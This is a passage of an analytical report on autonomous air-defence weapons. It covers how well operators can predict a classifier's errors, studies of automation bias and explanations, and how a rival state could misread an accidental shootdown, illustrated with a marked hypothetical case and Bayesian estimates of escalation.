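In untested conditions, the operator predicts an error for one in eight of the contacts the system gets wrong and one in eight of those it gets right. These predictions are useless for telling errors from correct classifications, yet agreement is higher than for ambiguous contacts. A commander who saw only the bottom row might send this operator to an unfamiliar border, believing the operator would catch 40% of errors in time.

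The choice of score also affects any rule based on predictability, such as the earlier example of 95% correct predictions in ambiguous cases. If the weapon fires in only 4% of those cases, an operator who always predicts that it will hold fire scores 96% and passes, but foresees none of the shots. The rule should also set a minimum share of shots that operators must foresee.

#### Rare errors

A real battery should make far fewer errors than the one in the example. If it mislabels 1 contact in 50,000, testers would need about a million ordinary contacts to collect 20 errors. No operator could review that many, so testers would have to mix in recorded contacts that the system is known to mislabel.

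However, an operator who meets one error in every ten contacts will probably look for errors more actively than a crew that sees one a year. UNIDIR notes that people find it very hard to stay vigilant while supervising a machine, and that error rates rise with time spent on such work even after careful selection and training. Operators are therefore likely to foresee a larger share of errors in a short test than on a night watch.

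### Predicting, trusting and correcting

Most experiments on people and military AI measure reliance by showing people the machine's advice and recording whether they follow it. They do not ask people to predict what the machine will do. To correct a misclassification, even an operator who predicts it needs the time, authority and equipment to stop the weapon.

A crew can have any one of these abilities without the others. It might know that the software labels silent contacts as hostile, but defer to the label because an officer has told it to trust the system. It might distrust a label but have no way to reach the launcher in time. And a crew that radios every contact can correct errors it did not predict.

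Some tests that appear to measure whether people can predict a system's individual decisions measure only whether they can estimate its overall reliability. *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) defines a user's mental model as an understanding of a system's strengths, weaknesses and the boundaries of its errors. It describes a 2023 experiment in which people estimated an AI agent's accuracy over rounds of 12 trivia questions and earned more for closer estimates. A participant could correctly expect nine right answers without knowing which three would be wrong. A battery commander needs an estimate of reliability to decide whether to switch the weapon on, but an operator watching a single contact needs to know how the weapon will classify that contact.

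*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025) cites several studies in which people struggled to predict when an AI system would err. It proposes judging lessons about a system's failures by how well people then predict its errors, rather than by how accurate the person and the AI are together. This also makes sense for weapons, because a skilled radar operator can raise the joint accuracy by identifying aircraft well while knowing nothing about the software. That skill is of little use if the weapon fires before the operator speaks.

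### Whether explanations help people predict

Developers often propose that the system show the reasons for each label. For example, a display might indicate that a steep descent contributed most to the label "hostile". In theory, an operator who sees enough of these reasons will learn how the classifier works.

Experiments on civilian software give this idea limited support. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) collected over 2,100 responses in forward and counterfactual tests. One method tested, LIME, estimates how much each part of an input pushed a model towards its answer. In both kinds of test, LIME helped people predict how a model would classify tabular data. With text, no method clearly improved both kinds of prediction. People gave some of their highest ratings to an explanation that combined several methods, but it did not noticeably improve their predictions. Crews who say they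 like a new display may therefore not be able to predict the weapon any better.

A radar track made up of speed, height and course is more like a row in a table than a passage of text, so the LIME result is mildly encouraging for air defence. It is less informative about camera images. UNIDIR also warns that LIME is sometimes unreliable.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) gave its participants more help. During a practice phase, they could change the examples and watch how the model's predictions and explanations changed. When they then predicted the model's output for new examples, they did only slightly better than random guessing, and access to explanations made no difference. This was true even for a linear model of text, which adds up a fixed weight for each word.

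Requiring a weapon's classifier to be "interpretable" will not ensure that operators can predict its classifications, unless they can also apply what they read in the model to a new contact in the time they have. Researchers usually call linear models interpretable because anyone can read the weights, but few people could remember thousands of weights and add them up for a new text. A rule that labels silent contacts hostile is predictable because it is short.

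#### Unfamiliar cases

Practice can make predictions worse when conditions change. Operators who practised on the familiar scenes in Shaya's radar experiment would learn to expect the network to succeed almost every time. If they still expected this in the new scenes, where the network mostly failed, the share of their predictions that were correct would fall from about 97% to 23%.

Explanations would help here only if they revealed why the network succeeded. An operator who learned that the network relied partly on the ground around the vehicle could expect errors on unfamiliar terrain, but one who learned only which part of each vehicle it had used would have no such warning. Testers can find out which kind of explanation the operators have absorbed by training them in one set of conditions and testing them in another. If the training raises d′ from 0.5 to 1.5 on familiar contacts but leaves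 it at 0 on unfamiliar ones, commanders should not rely on the training in other conditions.

### What people do with a machine's advice

Experiments on military tasks have mostly looked for automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence, and algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject good advice because it comes from a machine. The results seem to conflict, partly because the experiments measure different things.

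#### Aircraft identification in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. After five practice rounds with feedback, participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they could then change their answer after receiving advice that was right or wrong at random. The researchers told participants that the advice came from an AI or a human analyst, and described that adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training.

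People who knew least about AI had a 20% chance of changing their answer after receiving AI advice, compared with 25% for people with some background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret this as a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident.

This measure counts every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong, so it identifies who follows advice without clearly distinguishing those who follow it too much. Participants also got an average of only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5, and someone who can barely do the task has good reason to follow an adviser described as extensively tested.

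#### West Point cadets

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice, cadets followed wrong advice an estimated 8.3% of the time and civilians 18.2%, after adjusting for practice scores, AI background and other differences.

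The cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often when the adviser was described as extensively tested, whether it was an AI or a human. The civilians changed theirs about as often under either description. This is encouraging for training, since a good operator should pay attention to evidence of testing.

The comparison doesn't show that the cadets' training caused the difference. The cadets volunteered from a single course and took the survey three years after the civilians. They also got 77% correct in practice, against the civilians' 52%, and five practice rounds allow only a rough adjustment for skill. Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

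Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion in about 44% of the cadets' trials and 45% of the civilians'. These figures probably include trials in which people's first answer was already right, so they had nothing to change. Only about half of the trials had correct advice, so otherwise the figures would mean that people rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer.

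#### Disclosed reliability

An error rate is more precise than a description such as "extensively tested". Knowing that 80% of the contacts labelled "hostile" really are hostile helps operators decide how readily to trust that label, but it doesn't help them identify the exceptions. In signal detection terms, knowing the error rate can improve operators' bias (how readily they accept a label) but not their sensitivity (how well they distinguish correct labels from wrong ones). Crews should have the error rates for current conditions, and they also need training on the particular contacts that the system gets wrong.

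#### Simulated decisions to kill

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) found much greater reliance. In the first experiment, 135 people saw a series of eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A humanoid robot, either present in the room or projected on a screen, then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random. Finally, participants decided whether to launch a missile.

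When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases. Their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, although the robot had told them that it could be wrong and that the decisions were theirs. The robot's physical presence made little difference. In a second experiment, participants trusted the most humanlike of several virtual robots modestly more than the least humanlike.

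Participants still had some ability to spot bad advice. If they had been correct in 72.1% of the cases in which the robot disagreed, the published rates imply that they rejected its advice about 47% of the time when it was wrong and 28% of the time when it was right, a d′ of about 0.5. But they made these judgements after hearing the robot's view, so this doesn't measure how well they could have predicted that view.

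The task resembled a memory test more than target identification, and Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend it to model military procedures. Participants never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not discover that the advice was random. An operator whose battery fires at distant contacts may be in a similar position, because the true identity of many contacts never becomes known.

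#### Israeli military personnel

*Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, found the opposite tendency. Its abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments in which 2,015 Israeli military personnel used a replica of an AI system for recommending targets. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky, a co-author of the study, explains that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system. The gap was largest when a strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when the information was more detailed. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias, but Shereshevsky cautions that this is one study with clear limitations.

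The Israeli result is compatible with that of Holbrook and colleagues, because people might follow a machine far too often and a human officer even more often. The Israeli experiments compared an AI source with a human one, while Holbrook and colleagues had no human adviser. The tasks also differed, since Holbrook and colleagues' participants had just seen eight images flash past and had good reason to doubt their own memory.

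A higher approval rate also doesn't mean that explanations improved officers' judgement. If detailed information makes officers approve AI recommendations more often whether or not the targets are valid, it increases wrong strikes along with right ones. The abstract describes the explanations as encouraging more thoughtful evaluation. To test that claim, researchers would need to include recommendations they know are wrong and see whether officers reject more of them when given explanations.

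Smaller studies also suggest that people are reluctant to rely on machine advice. The Australian Army Research Centre concluded from simulations of lethal-force decisions that people may give no weight to an AI aid's data. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of robot and human advisers in military ethics, participants often doubted the robot's moral judgement, and none of those it advised said they followed it blindly. But people may not know how much advice affects them, or may not want to admit it.

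Aversion and bias have different consequences when a weapon fires unless someone stops it than when a system only gives advice. An operator who trusts the weapon too much lets mistaken shots go ahead, while one who trusts it too little stops justified shots or switches off the automatic mode just before a missile raid. Both operators need to know when the system is likely to be wrong, and telling them to trust it more or less would not necessarily help.

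### Training

Operators learn little about rare errors from ordinary experience. If a battery classifies 500 contacts a day and mislabels 1 in 50,000, its crew encounters an error about once every 100 days, and may not notice it. Highly reliable systems may also make people less careful. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied.

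Training can make up for this by showing crews many known errors in a short time. An instructor could take the software's worst test results, group them by cause, and have operators predict each label before seeing it. UNIDIR recommends that training cover where a system is most vulnerable and how it changes from one environment to another. It cites an expert who thinks engineers find it easier to present a system's strengths than its weaknesses, so the government's testers may be better able to choose the examples.

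Some evidence suggests that an organisation's habits matter as much as its equipment. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares the US Army's Patriot with the Navy's Aegis. It concludes that training, doctrine and procedures can build automation bias into how a system is used, and that efforts to reduce this bias can succeed, although mishaps remain possible when people are under stress. The Gettysburg shootdown was a mishap on an Aegis ship. Because the two systems also have different missions, crews and histories, comparing them cannot show how much of the difference comes from training.

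Training also goes out of date, because an operator who has learned how one version of a network behaves may predict the next version badly and with unjustified confidence. UNIDIR warns of habit transfer, in which people treat a new interface as if it were the old one. A short prediction test after each major update would reveal this. If the operators' d′ has dropped, they need retraining before the battery returns to automatic fire, even if the new software makes fewer errors than the old.

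### Explanations and simpler displays in use

An explanation that helps in training may be useless during an engagement. UNIDIR distinguishes explanations of what a system has done, which help with reviews and training, from displays that show what it is doing now. Reading a chart of contributing factors takes time, and an operator with half a minute per contact may do better to spend it calling the aircraft. UNIDIR also warns that dashboards built to explain AI add complexity, which can weaken human control.

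Experience also affects the result. A study from the National Intelligence University (2023) found that experienced professionals did cognitive tasks more accurately with an AI agent whose recommendations were more explainable, but people who considered themselves experts engaged with more sophisticated algorithms only grudgingly. Self-described non-experts became more likely to accept the agent's recommendations when it varied how it presented them. Changing how a recommendation is presented doesn't make it more accurate, so designers should check whether a new display has only made people more compliant.

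Simpler displays can leave out the clue an operator needs, though they appeal for the same reason as short rules. A screen that shows only "hostile, 98%", for example, hides a failed transponder check. A better display would show the label, the result of the last equipment check, and a warning when conditions are outside the tested range. Kahn and colleagues cite research that found the most effective designs prompt users to verify a recommendation independently. It also found that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

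Testers can settle such questions for a particular weapon by giving two groups of operators different displays and comparing their predictions. With 20 operators in each group and 200 contacts per operator, as in the example above, they could usually detect a difference of about 0.3 in d′, although the difference would need to be somewhat larger if the operators' skills vary widely. They should also run the comparison on unfamiliar contacts, because a display that highlights known weaknesses may lead operators to overlook new ones.

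None of the experiments described here measured how well the crew of a fielded, highly autonomous weapon could predict its classifications. They used civilian models, simulated aids or a replica of a system that recommends targets to people. Armed forces could run the test on a system such as Patriot, using recorded tracks and crews already in training, and some may have done so privately. As with adversarial tests, they would have good reason to keep the cases secret. They could still publish the method, the number of operators and the share of errors predicted in each group without revealing which contacts caused the errors.

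## How a rival state could misread an unexpected engagement

If an autonomous air defence battery shoots down an aircraft belonging to a nuclear-armed rival, the rival's leaders have to interpret the shootdown from ambiguous evidence. It could be the start of a planned attack, the act of a local commander without orders, or a software error, and the wrong conclusion could lead to war.

Most writing on this danger is theoretical. Horowitz (2026) reviews the debate over AI and nuclear risk in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* and finds logical arguments on both sides, but no evidence yet that could settle it.

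### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold at least one side considers important. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, distinguishes three kinds in *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025):

- Deliberate escalation is what a state intends. For example, it bombs a rival's air bases to stop an invasion.
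- Inadvertent escalation follows from a deliberate act whose author did not expect it to cross the rival's threshold. For example, a state bombs a radar that it thinks only guides air defence missiles, but the rival also relies on that radar to warn of a nuclear attack.
- Accidental escalation follows from a mistaken or unauthorised act, such as firing at a patrol aircraft that the software took for a bomber.

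A crisis can involve more than one kind of escalation. Johnson (2021), in *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines*, points out that a leader who uses nuclear weapons after a false alarm acts deliberately, but on a mistaken belief.

Autonomous weapons can also produce escalation that fits these definitions poorly. *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper by Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre for the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that an autonomous system can follow its programming exactly and still do something its commanders would not have wanted. Suppose the battery fires at a correctly identified fighter while its government is trying to avoid a clash. The escalation is inadvertent if the relevant act is switching the battery on, but it looks accidental if the relevant act is the shot.

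### A hypothetical case

Suppose two nuclear-armed states dispute a stretch of coast. The defender, which holds the coast, has put the battery there in automatic mode, with an operator who can stop it. The rival flies an aircraft along the coast every day to search for submarines that might be following its own missile submarines, which carry part of its nuclear arsenal.

One evening, in heavy rain, the aircraft descends and turns towards the coast to look at a ship. Its transponder is off. Its speed, height and course fit both a patrol aircraft and a bomber about to launch a missile. The classifier, trained on wartime traffic, labels it "attacking aircraft" with a score of 0.99, and the battery fires. The times below are invented and start from the first detection:

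| Time | Event | What the defender's side knows | What the rival's side knows | Time to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | The software labels the aircraft "attacking" | The label and the score | The aircraft is on patrol, with no orders to attack | Operator: 10 seconds to stop the launch |
| 30 seconds | The battery fires | A missile is in the air | The crew may receive a missile warning | Operator: 40 seconds to destroy the missile in flight, if its design allows this |
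| 70 seconds | The missile hits | The track has disappeared | Controllers have lost contact with the aircraft | None |
| 10 minutes | Reports reach both capitals | The battery fired without a specific order | A missile from the coast probably hit the aircraft | Leaders: hours, or minutes if they expect a larger attack |
| 1 hour | The defender announces a malfunction | Engineers have begun to examine the records | The defender denies ordering the shot, but may be lying | The same |

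The defender's leaders know they did not order an attack and may assume this is obvious to the rival. But the rival can't see the score, the training data or the battery's rules. It knows only that a guided missile from the defender's coast killed the crew of an aircraft that helps protect its nuclear submarines. Even an honest explanation may come too late. The US Navy published its investigation of the Gettysburg shootdown about a year afterward.

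How long the rival's leaders have to decide on a response depends partly on their own nuclear forces. According to SIPRI, Russia and the United States keep weapons that they can launch within minutes, on warning of an attack. France has no such policy, and China and India typically store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, so they would need longer. Neighbours such as India and Pakistan have less warning because missiles between them travel a short distance. Losing one aircraft would put leaders in any of these states under pressure to decide within minutes only if they believed that an attack on their nuclear forces was about to follow.

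In this case the rival moves its mobile missiles out of their bases so that a surprise attack can't destroy them, and sends a helicopter to look for survivors. The helicopter approaches from the same direction in the same rain, so the battery may fire at it too unless someone has switched off the automatic mode. After three hours the rival bombs the battery. Its leaders consider this a limited reply, but the bombs also destroy a nearby radar that the defender uses to watch for nuclear missiles.

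The defender's leaders now see mobile missiles leaving base and a gap in their own warning system. Each government can believe it has only defended itself. The shootdown was accidental, the bombing was deliberate, and the damage to the defender's nuclear warning system was inadvertent.

### Why leaders might assume the worst

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976) that people tend to see a rival's behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is. The rival's analysts might notice that the aircraft was hunting submarines, that the defender's fleet had sailed the day before, and that the weather made a rescue difficult. Analysts already looking for a plan would see one in these facts, even though they could all be coincidental.

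Iran's leaders called the 1988 shootdown of Iran Air 655 deliberate, although the United States insisted it was an accident. An article in The Forge, an Australian defence website, treats this as an example of a rival mistaking a machine's error for aggression. But the crew made the error, not the ship's Aegis combat system. The case therefore shows that a government can read an error as an attack, but not that automation made this more likely.

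Jervis also wrote about the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less secure. When the rival moves its missiles to protect them, the defender can't distinguish this from preparing for a first strike. According to Johnson, Jervis thought the fear of being exploited drives the dilemma most strongly. In this case, each side fears that the other will use a pause to prepare.

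#### Threats to nuclear forces

Barry Posen, another American political scientist, studied how a conventional war could become nuclear without either side planning it. He named the security dilemma, the confusion of war, and offensive military plans as the main causes. He was particularly concerned about conventional attacks that threaten an opponent's nuclear forces. For example, an attacker might bomb air defences to protect its own pilots, but the opponent might believe the attacker is clearing a path to its nuclear missiles.

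The danger of misreading an engagement is greater when the same equipment serves both nuclear and conventional war. SIPRI cites US early-warning satellites, which detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher, whose missiles can carry either kind of warhead. Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine also puts more emphasis on attacks from the air as a possible reason for using nuclear weapons, and explicitly includes uncrewed aircraft.

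Posen's argument applies only partly to a single shootdown. Losing one patrol aircraft hardly weakens a nuclear arsenal, and the rival would have little reason to fear for its submarines if the battery had hit an ordinary transport plane. The bombing of the warning radar fits his argument much better, so the choice of reply may matter more than the original error.

#### What AI adds

Johnson applies Posen's three causes to AI and concludes that AI will probably make all three worse. AI can help conventional weapons find and destroy mobile missiles and submarines, so a state may fear it must use its nuclear weapons before it loses them. Leaders also have less time and more information to sort through, some of it false. In the hypothetical case, a faked video of the crew's bodies could increase public pressure to retaliate before anyone has examined the wreckage.

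Johnson also draws on prospect theory, a psychological account in which people take greater risks to avoid or recover a loss than to make a gain. A rival that has lost an aircraft, and thinks it is about to lose the coast as well, may take risks it would have rejected earlier.

Johnson writes mostly about attacks on nuclear forces, cyberattacks and disinformation, and he offers little direct evidence about misclassified targets. His argument explains why a rival may already be afraid when the battery fires, but it can't show how often such a shot would lead to escalation. In another article, *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, he acknowledges that the discussion is largely speculative because AI has yet to affect a real crisis in ways researchers can study.

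### Speed and interacting systems

In the hypothetical case, the battery reacted to a crewed aircraft. If both sides use autonomous systems, those systems can also react to each other. Horowitz and Scharre warn in their paper for CNAS that even systems that follow simple rules could interact in unexpected ways, as trading algorithms have in financial markets.

Suppose the battery's radar tracks an aircraft more closely if it detects jamming, and the rival's drones jam any radar that tracks them closely. When the radar passes over a drone, the drone jams it, the radar responds by tracking more closely, and the drone jams harder. If each exchange takes half a second, there are ten in five seconds. Suppose the battery's software also treats every burst of jamming as independent evidence of an attack, with a likelihood ratio of 2. Ten bursts then multiply its estimated odds of an attack by about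 1,000. But the bursts weren't independent, because all ten came from one rule in the drone's software, and nobody on either side had decided to attack.

Human crews can also provoke each other, but they can follow an order such as "defend our territorial claims, but don't start a war". Horowitz and Scharre, who give this example, wrote in 2021 that even the most advanced AI systems could not understand such broad guidance. That is no longer true of AI in general, since language models can now discuss what such an order implies, but it still applies to a classifier that only labels radar tracks. Its designers have to turn the order into thresholds and rules before the crisis, without knowing what the crisis will be about.

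Stopping the fighting may also be difficult. Militaries value autonomous weapons partly because they keep working when the enemy jams their communications, but the jamming also prevents their own commanders from recalling them. If the two governments agreed to a ceasefire while the battery's link was down, the battery could shoot down another aircraft an hour later. The rival would then have to decide whether the defender had broken the agreement. Horowitz and Scharre cite an earlier example of this problem, the Battle of New Orleans, which British and American troops fought in 1815 before news of the peace treaty had reached them.

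Speed can also change what leaders do before anything goes wrong. Horowitz describes the worry that a state might expect to lose a fast conventional war before its leaders could make a reasoned decision about nuclear weapons. To avoid this, it might plan to launch on warning, or give local commanders the authority to launch. Either choice would make an accident with an air defence battery more likely to escalate. However, he also notes that nuclear powers already plan for rapid conventional defeats, and that software that detects missile launches sooner could give leaders more time to think.

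### How an engagement changes the rival's belief

Bayes' rule, which the battery's software can use to classify an aircraft, also shows how the rival might interpret the shootdown. Suppose that before it happens, the rival sees a 10% chance that the defender is planning an attack. It thinks that an attack would involve an engagement like this one 80% of the time, and that without a plan there is a 5% chance of such an engagement by error during the crisis. After the shootdown, its belief in a planned attack should be

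(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.05) = 0.08 / 0.125 = 64%.

The result depends heavily on how likely the rival thinks an error was:

| Chance of an engagement by error | Likelihood ratio in favour of a plan | Belief in a planned attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 160 | 95% |
| 5% | 16 | 64% |
| 30% | 2.7 | 23% |

The rival has to estimate the chance of at least one error during the whole crisis, but testers usually measure errors per contact. Suppose the battery would fire by mistake at one patrol in 1,000. The chance of at least one error is then about 0.5% if the rival flies five patrols, 5% if it flies 50, and 30% if it flies 360. The same weapon can therefore match any row of the table, depending on the number of patrols. The rival doesn't know the error rate per patrol, and the defender may not either.

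A rival that overestimates the weapon's reliability will underestimate the chance of an error. Johnson reports that Chinese analysts tend to overestimate US military AI, often because they rely on outdated or inaccurate projections. Horowitz describes "hype periods" in which the users of a new technology think it works better than it does. A rival watching from outside could make the same mistake. If its leaders think the chance of an error is 0.5% when it is really 30%, they will be 95% sure of an attack when they should be 23% sure.

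The rival's conclusion also depends on its prior suspicion. With the chance of error held at 5%, a 1% suspicion would rise to only 14%, while a 30% suspicion would rise to 87%. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* lists a tendency to exaggerate the probability of an imminent attack among the psychological causes of crisis instability. This bias would raise the prior suspicion just when a battery is most likely to encounter the rival's aircraft.

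#### A second shootdown

If the battery also hits the rescue helicopter, the rival has to judge how much one error would raise the chance of another. Suppose a planned attack would include this second shot 80% of the time. If the rival treats errors as independent and again gives a second one a 5% chance, its belief that the attack was planned rises from 64% to 97%. If it allows for a repeated software fault and gives a second error a 50% chance, that belief rises only to 74%.

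People who are used to human error may think a repeated error is unlikely, like the former pilot who could not imagine three accidental launches over Kuwait. They could then mistake a repeated software fault for a deliberate campaign.

#### From belief to response

Whether the rival should attack at a belief of 64% depends on how bad its leaders think each mistake would be. The formula for the battery's firing threshold applies to them as well. Suppose they think that attacking a defender who had no plan to attack would be nine times as bad as waiting while a real attack begins. They should then attack only if their belief exceeds 90%, so they would hold back at 64% but not at 95%. If they fear losing their nuclear forces by waiting, they may consider the two mistakes equally bad. The threshold then falls to 50%, and they would attack at 64%.

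Leaders don't usually calculate like this, and the numbers are invented. Real governments also have options between doing nothing and attacking, such as protesting, raising their alert level or demanding an explanation. But the calculation shows what advisers disagree about when some want to wait and others want to strike. They may disagree about the defender's plans, the weapon's reliability or the danger of waiting, and each view would take different information to change.

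### The effect of a reputation for error

If a rival considers a weapon unreliable, a single shot from it is less alarming, and the probability the rival assigns to an attack rises only to 23%. A state might therefore seem safer if its rivals considered its weapons less reliable.

Taken literally, this reasoning implies that making a bad weapon moderately better could increase the danger of a misreading, while making it much better would reduce the danger again. Suppose the rival retaliates whenever its belief exceeds 50%, and it estimates the error rate accurately. A battery with a 30% chance of an error would never cause retaliation by mistake, because the rival would always suspect an error. A battery with a 5% chance would cause mistaken retaliation in 5% of crises without a plan, and one with a 0.5% chance would cause it in 0.5% of them. On these numbers, the danger is greatest when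 the chance of an error is just below 9%, where the rival's belief is still slightly above 50%.

An unreliable weapon is not worth keeping just because a rival might more readily believe that it fired by mistake. It would shoot down an aircraft in about three crises out of ten, and the rival might retaliate for the deaths even if it believed they were a mistake. The rival might also misjudge the weapon's error rate.

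Deliberate signals would also become harder to read. Suppose the defender shoots down an uncrewed aircraft on purpose, to warn the rival away from the coast. With the same numbers, a rival that expects errors would see only a 23% chance that the defender meant it, and might send another aircraft the next day. The defender may then conclude that the rival has ignored its warning and choose a more violent response. CNAS raises the general problem that a rival may not know whether fire from an autonomous system is a signal from political leaders or an accident.

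A government with an unreliable weapon could also order an attack, call it a malfunction, and hope to avoid retaliation. According to Lawfare, a US website on national security law, lying is easier when a technology leaves little evidence of planned wrongdoing, and easier still without agreed rules of behaviour. If the battery's records stay secret, outsiders can't tell whether an attack was ordered or resulted from a misclassification.

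Rivals would learn to expect false claims of error. Suppose they raise their prior probability of a planned attack from 10% to 25% because the excuse makes attacks more attractive. Even with a 30% chance of error, they would then put the probability that a shootdown was planned at 47% instead of 23%. A reputation for error would therefore reassure rivals much less, even when a state had made an honest mistake.

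If the battery gains a reputation for being dangerous, the rival might keep its patrols further away, which would reduce encounters. *Deterrence in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* suggests that uncertainty about an AI-enabled weapon could make an opponent more cautious. But if the coast is disputed, staying away looks like giving up the claim, so the rival might send escorts with its patrols instead. More armed aircraft would then come within the battery's range, and these are harder to tell from attackers.

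### Reasons to expect restraint

A government that loses an aircraft may find it easier to delay retaliation if nobody was aboard. In 2019, after Iran shot down a US surveillance drone, President Trump ordered a strike on Iran and cancelled it less than an hour before it was due, according to The Forge. The United States used cyberattacks instead. The Forge also cites wargames and surveys by the political scientist Erik Lin-Greenberg in which participants retaliated less aggressively after losing drones than after losing crewed aircraft.

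This evidence concerns what the victim lost, not what kind of weapon fired. It suggests that a battery that mistakenly shoots down a drone is less dangerous than one that kills a crew, but it gives little indication of whether the rival would believe it was a mistake. The prospect of losing only a drone can also encourage states to take risks. The Forge argues that states provoke each other more readily with or against uncrewed aircraft, and describes a 2018 clash that began when Israel shot down an Iranian drone and ended with the loss of a crewed Israeli fighter and strikes near Damascus.

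#### An error as a way to back down

Blaming the machine can help both governments avoid escalation. The defender can apologise without admitting that it ordered an attack or that its officers are incompetent. The rival's leaders can tell their public that they don't need to avenge a software fault. They might accept this explanation even if they doubt it, provided they want to avoid a war more than they want to punish the defender.

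Announcing a malfunction should not, by itself, change the rival's beliefs much. If a state would announce one 90% of the time after an honest error and 70% of the time after a planned attack, the announcement lowers the rival's belief that the attack was planned only from 64% to 58%. An act that would put an attacker at a disadvantage is more convincing. If the defender switches off every battery on the coast, which a state might do half the time after an honest error but only 5% of the time after a planned attack, that belief falls from 64% to 15%.

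Leaders can also close off this way out by speaking too soon. Johnson notes that public threats make it harder to back down without losing face. If the rival's president has already called the shootdown an act of war, accepting that it was a software fault means admitting a mistake. The defender can have the same effect by denying that its battery fired and then having to change its story.

#### Human error

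Human crews misidentify targets too, as the past shootdowns show. Horowitz points out that tired, angry or badly trained people make fatal mistakes in war, and that algorithms might reduce some of these. Horowitz and Scharre acknowledged in their earlier paper that rivals already struggle to tell whether a human commander's action reflects the government's wishes.

The autonomous battery should therefore be compared with the crew it would replace. If a crew would cause a mistaken engagement in 5% of crises and the battery in 0.5%, the battery would cause far fewer incidents, but the rival would be more likely to read each one as an attack. The Forge argues that critics should look less at the rate of errors than at the number and severity of those that escape human supervisors. Undetected errors are dangerous because nobody stops the battery from firing again, but the overall rate also matters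 because it determines how often a state has a mistaken engagement to explain.

An investigator can also ask a ship's captain why he fired, and the rival may have met him or studied his training. Investigators can't question software this way, but with complete records, engineers could reproduce its decision, which nobody can do with a captain's. Whether a machine's error is harder to explain than a person's will depend largely on what the weapon recorded and how much of that record the defender is willing to show.

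#### Control and the fear of waiting

Horowitz also argues that many predictions of AI-caused nuclear escalation assume that governments will act against their own interests. Leaders generally want to keep control over escalation, and militaries want weapons that work. This argument is persuasive for nuclear launch decisions, which governments have strong reasons to keep in human hands, but weaker for a coastal battery, because militaries already let some air defences fire automatically when missiles may arrive within seconds. Horowitz and Scharre also warned that competition could push militaries to cut testing short, even if they would prefer reliable weapons.

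The disagreement may depend most on how secure the rival considers its nuclear forces. Horowitz expects states to take fewer dangerous risks with AI if they trust their ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. Such states should also be able to wait longer after a shootdown, since even a successful surprise attack would not disarm them. According to SIPRI, large and varied arsenals will probably remain relatively secure, but smaller ones, such as those of India, North Korea and Pakistan, may become more vulnerable to AI-enabled weapons.

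The rival can also learn more by waiting. Suppose an hour without further strikes would follow a planned attack only 10% of the time, but an isolated error 95% of the time. If that hour passes without another strike, the rival's belief in an attack should fall from 64% to 16%. A government with submarines safely at sea can wait for this evidence, but one that expects to lose its missiles within the hour may be unable to.

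## What wargames, experiments and real crises show

No published study appears to have directly tested the full sequence, in which an autonomous weapon misclassifies and attacks a rival's aircraft or ship, and the rival's leaders must judge whether the attack was planned. The available evidence comes from wargames and surveys that test parts of this sequence, and from a few real crises that partly resemble it.

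### An AI weapon that kills by mistake

In the closest experiment, *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), 214 people with academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds played senior US officials in 48 teams. In the scenario, Chinese militia boats harass a US carrier group near the Taiwan Strait. The group has a new AI defence system that can distinguish friend from foe and fire by itself, but nobody has used it in a crisis.

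In the first round, the teams recommended rules for using the system. Some teams read that it had assessed threats correctly 95–99% of the time in tests, and others that the figure was 70–85%. The researchers also varied how well the crew was trained. In the second round, the president had switched the system on, whatever the team had advised, and a destroyer in the system had fired on militia boats, causing heavy casualties. All teams learned that the weapon had not performed as intended. Some then read that China was asserting control over the seas and airspace around Taiwan, and others that it had called for calm and its boats had withdrawn.

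China's behaviour affected what the teams recommended, but the system's accuracy and the crew's training had no statistically significant effect. The accuracy result is only weak evidence that experts pay little attention to a weapon's error rate when they decide how to use it. If the teams were split evenly, only about 24 read each accuracy figure. With groups that small, the experiment could reliably detect only a very large difference, such as 30% of teams in one group and 70% in the other allowing automatic fire.

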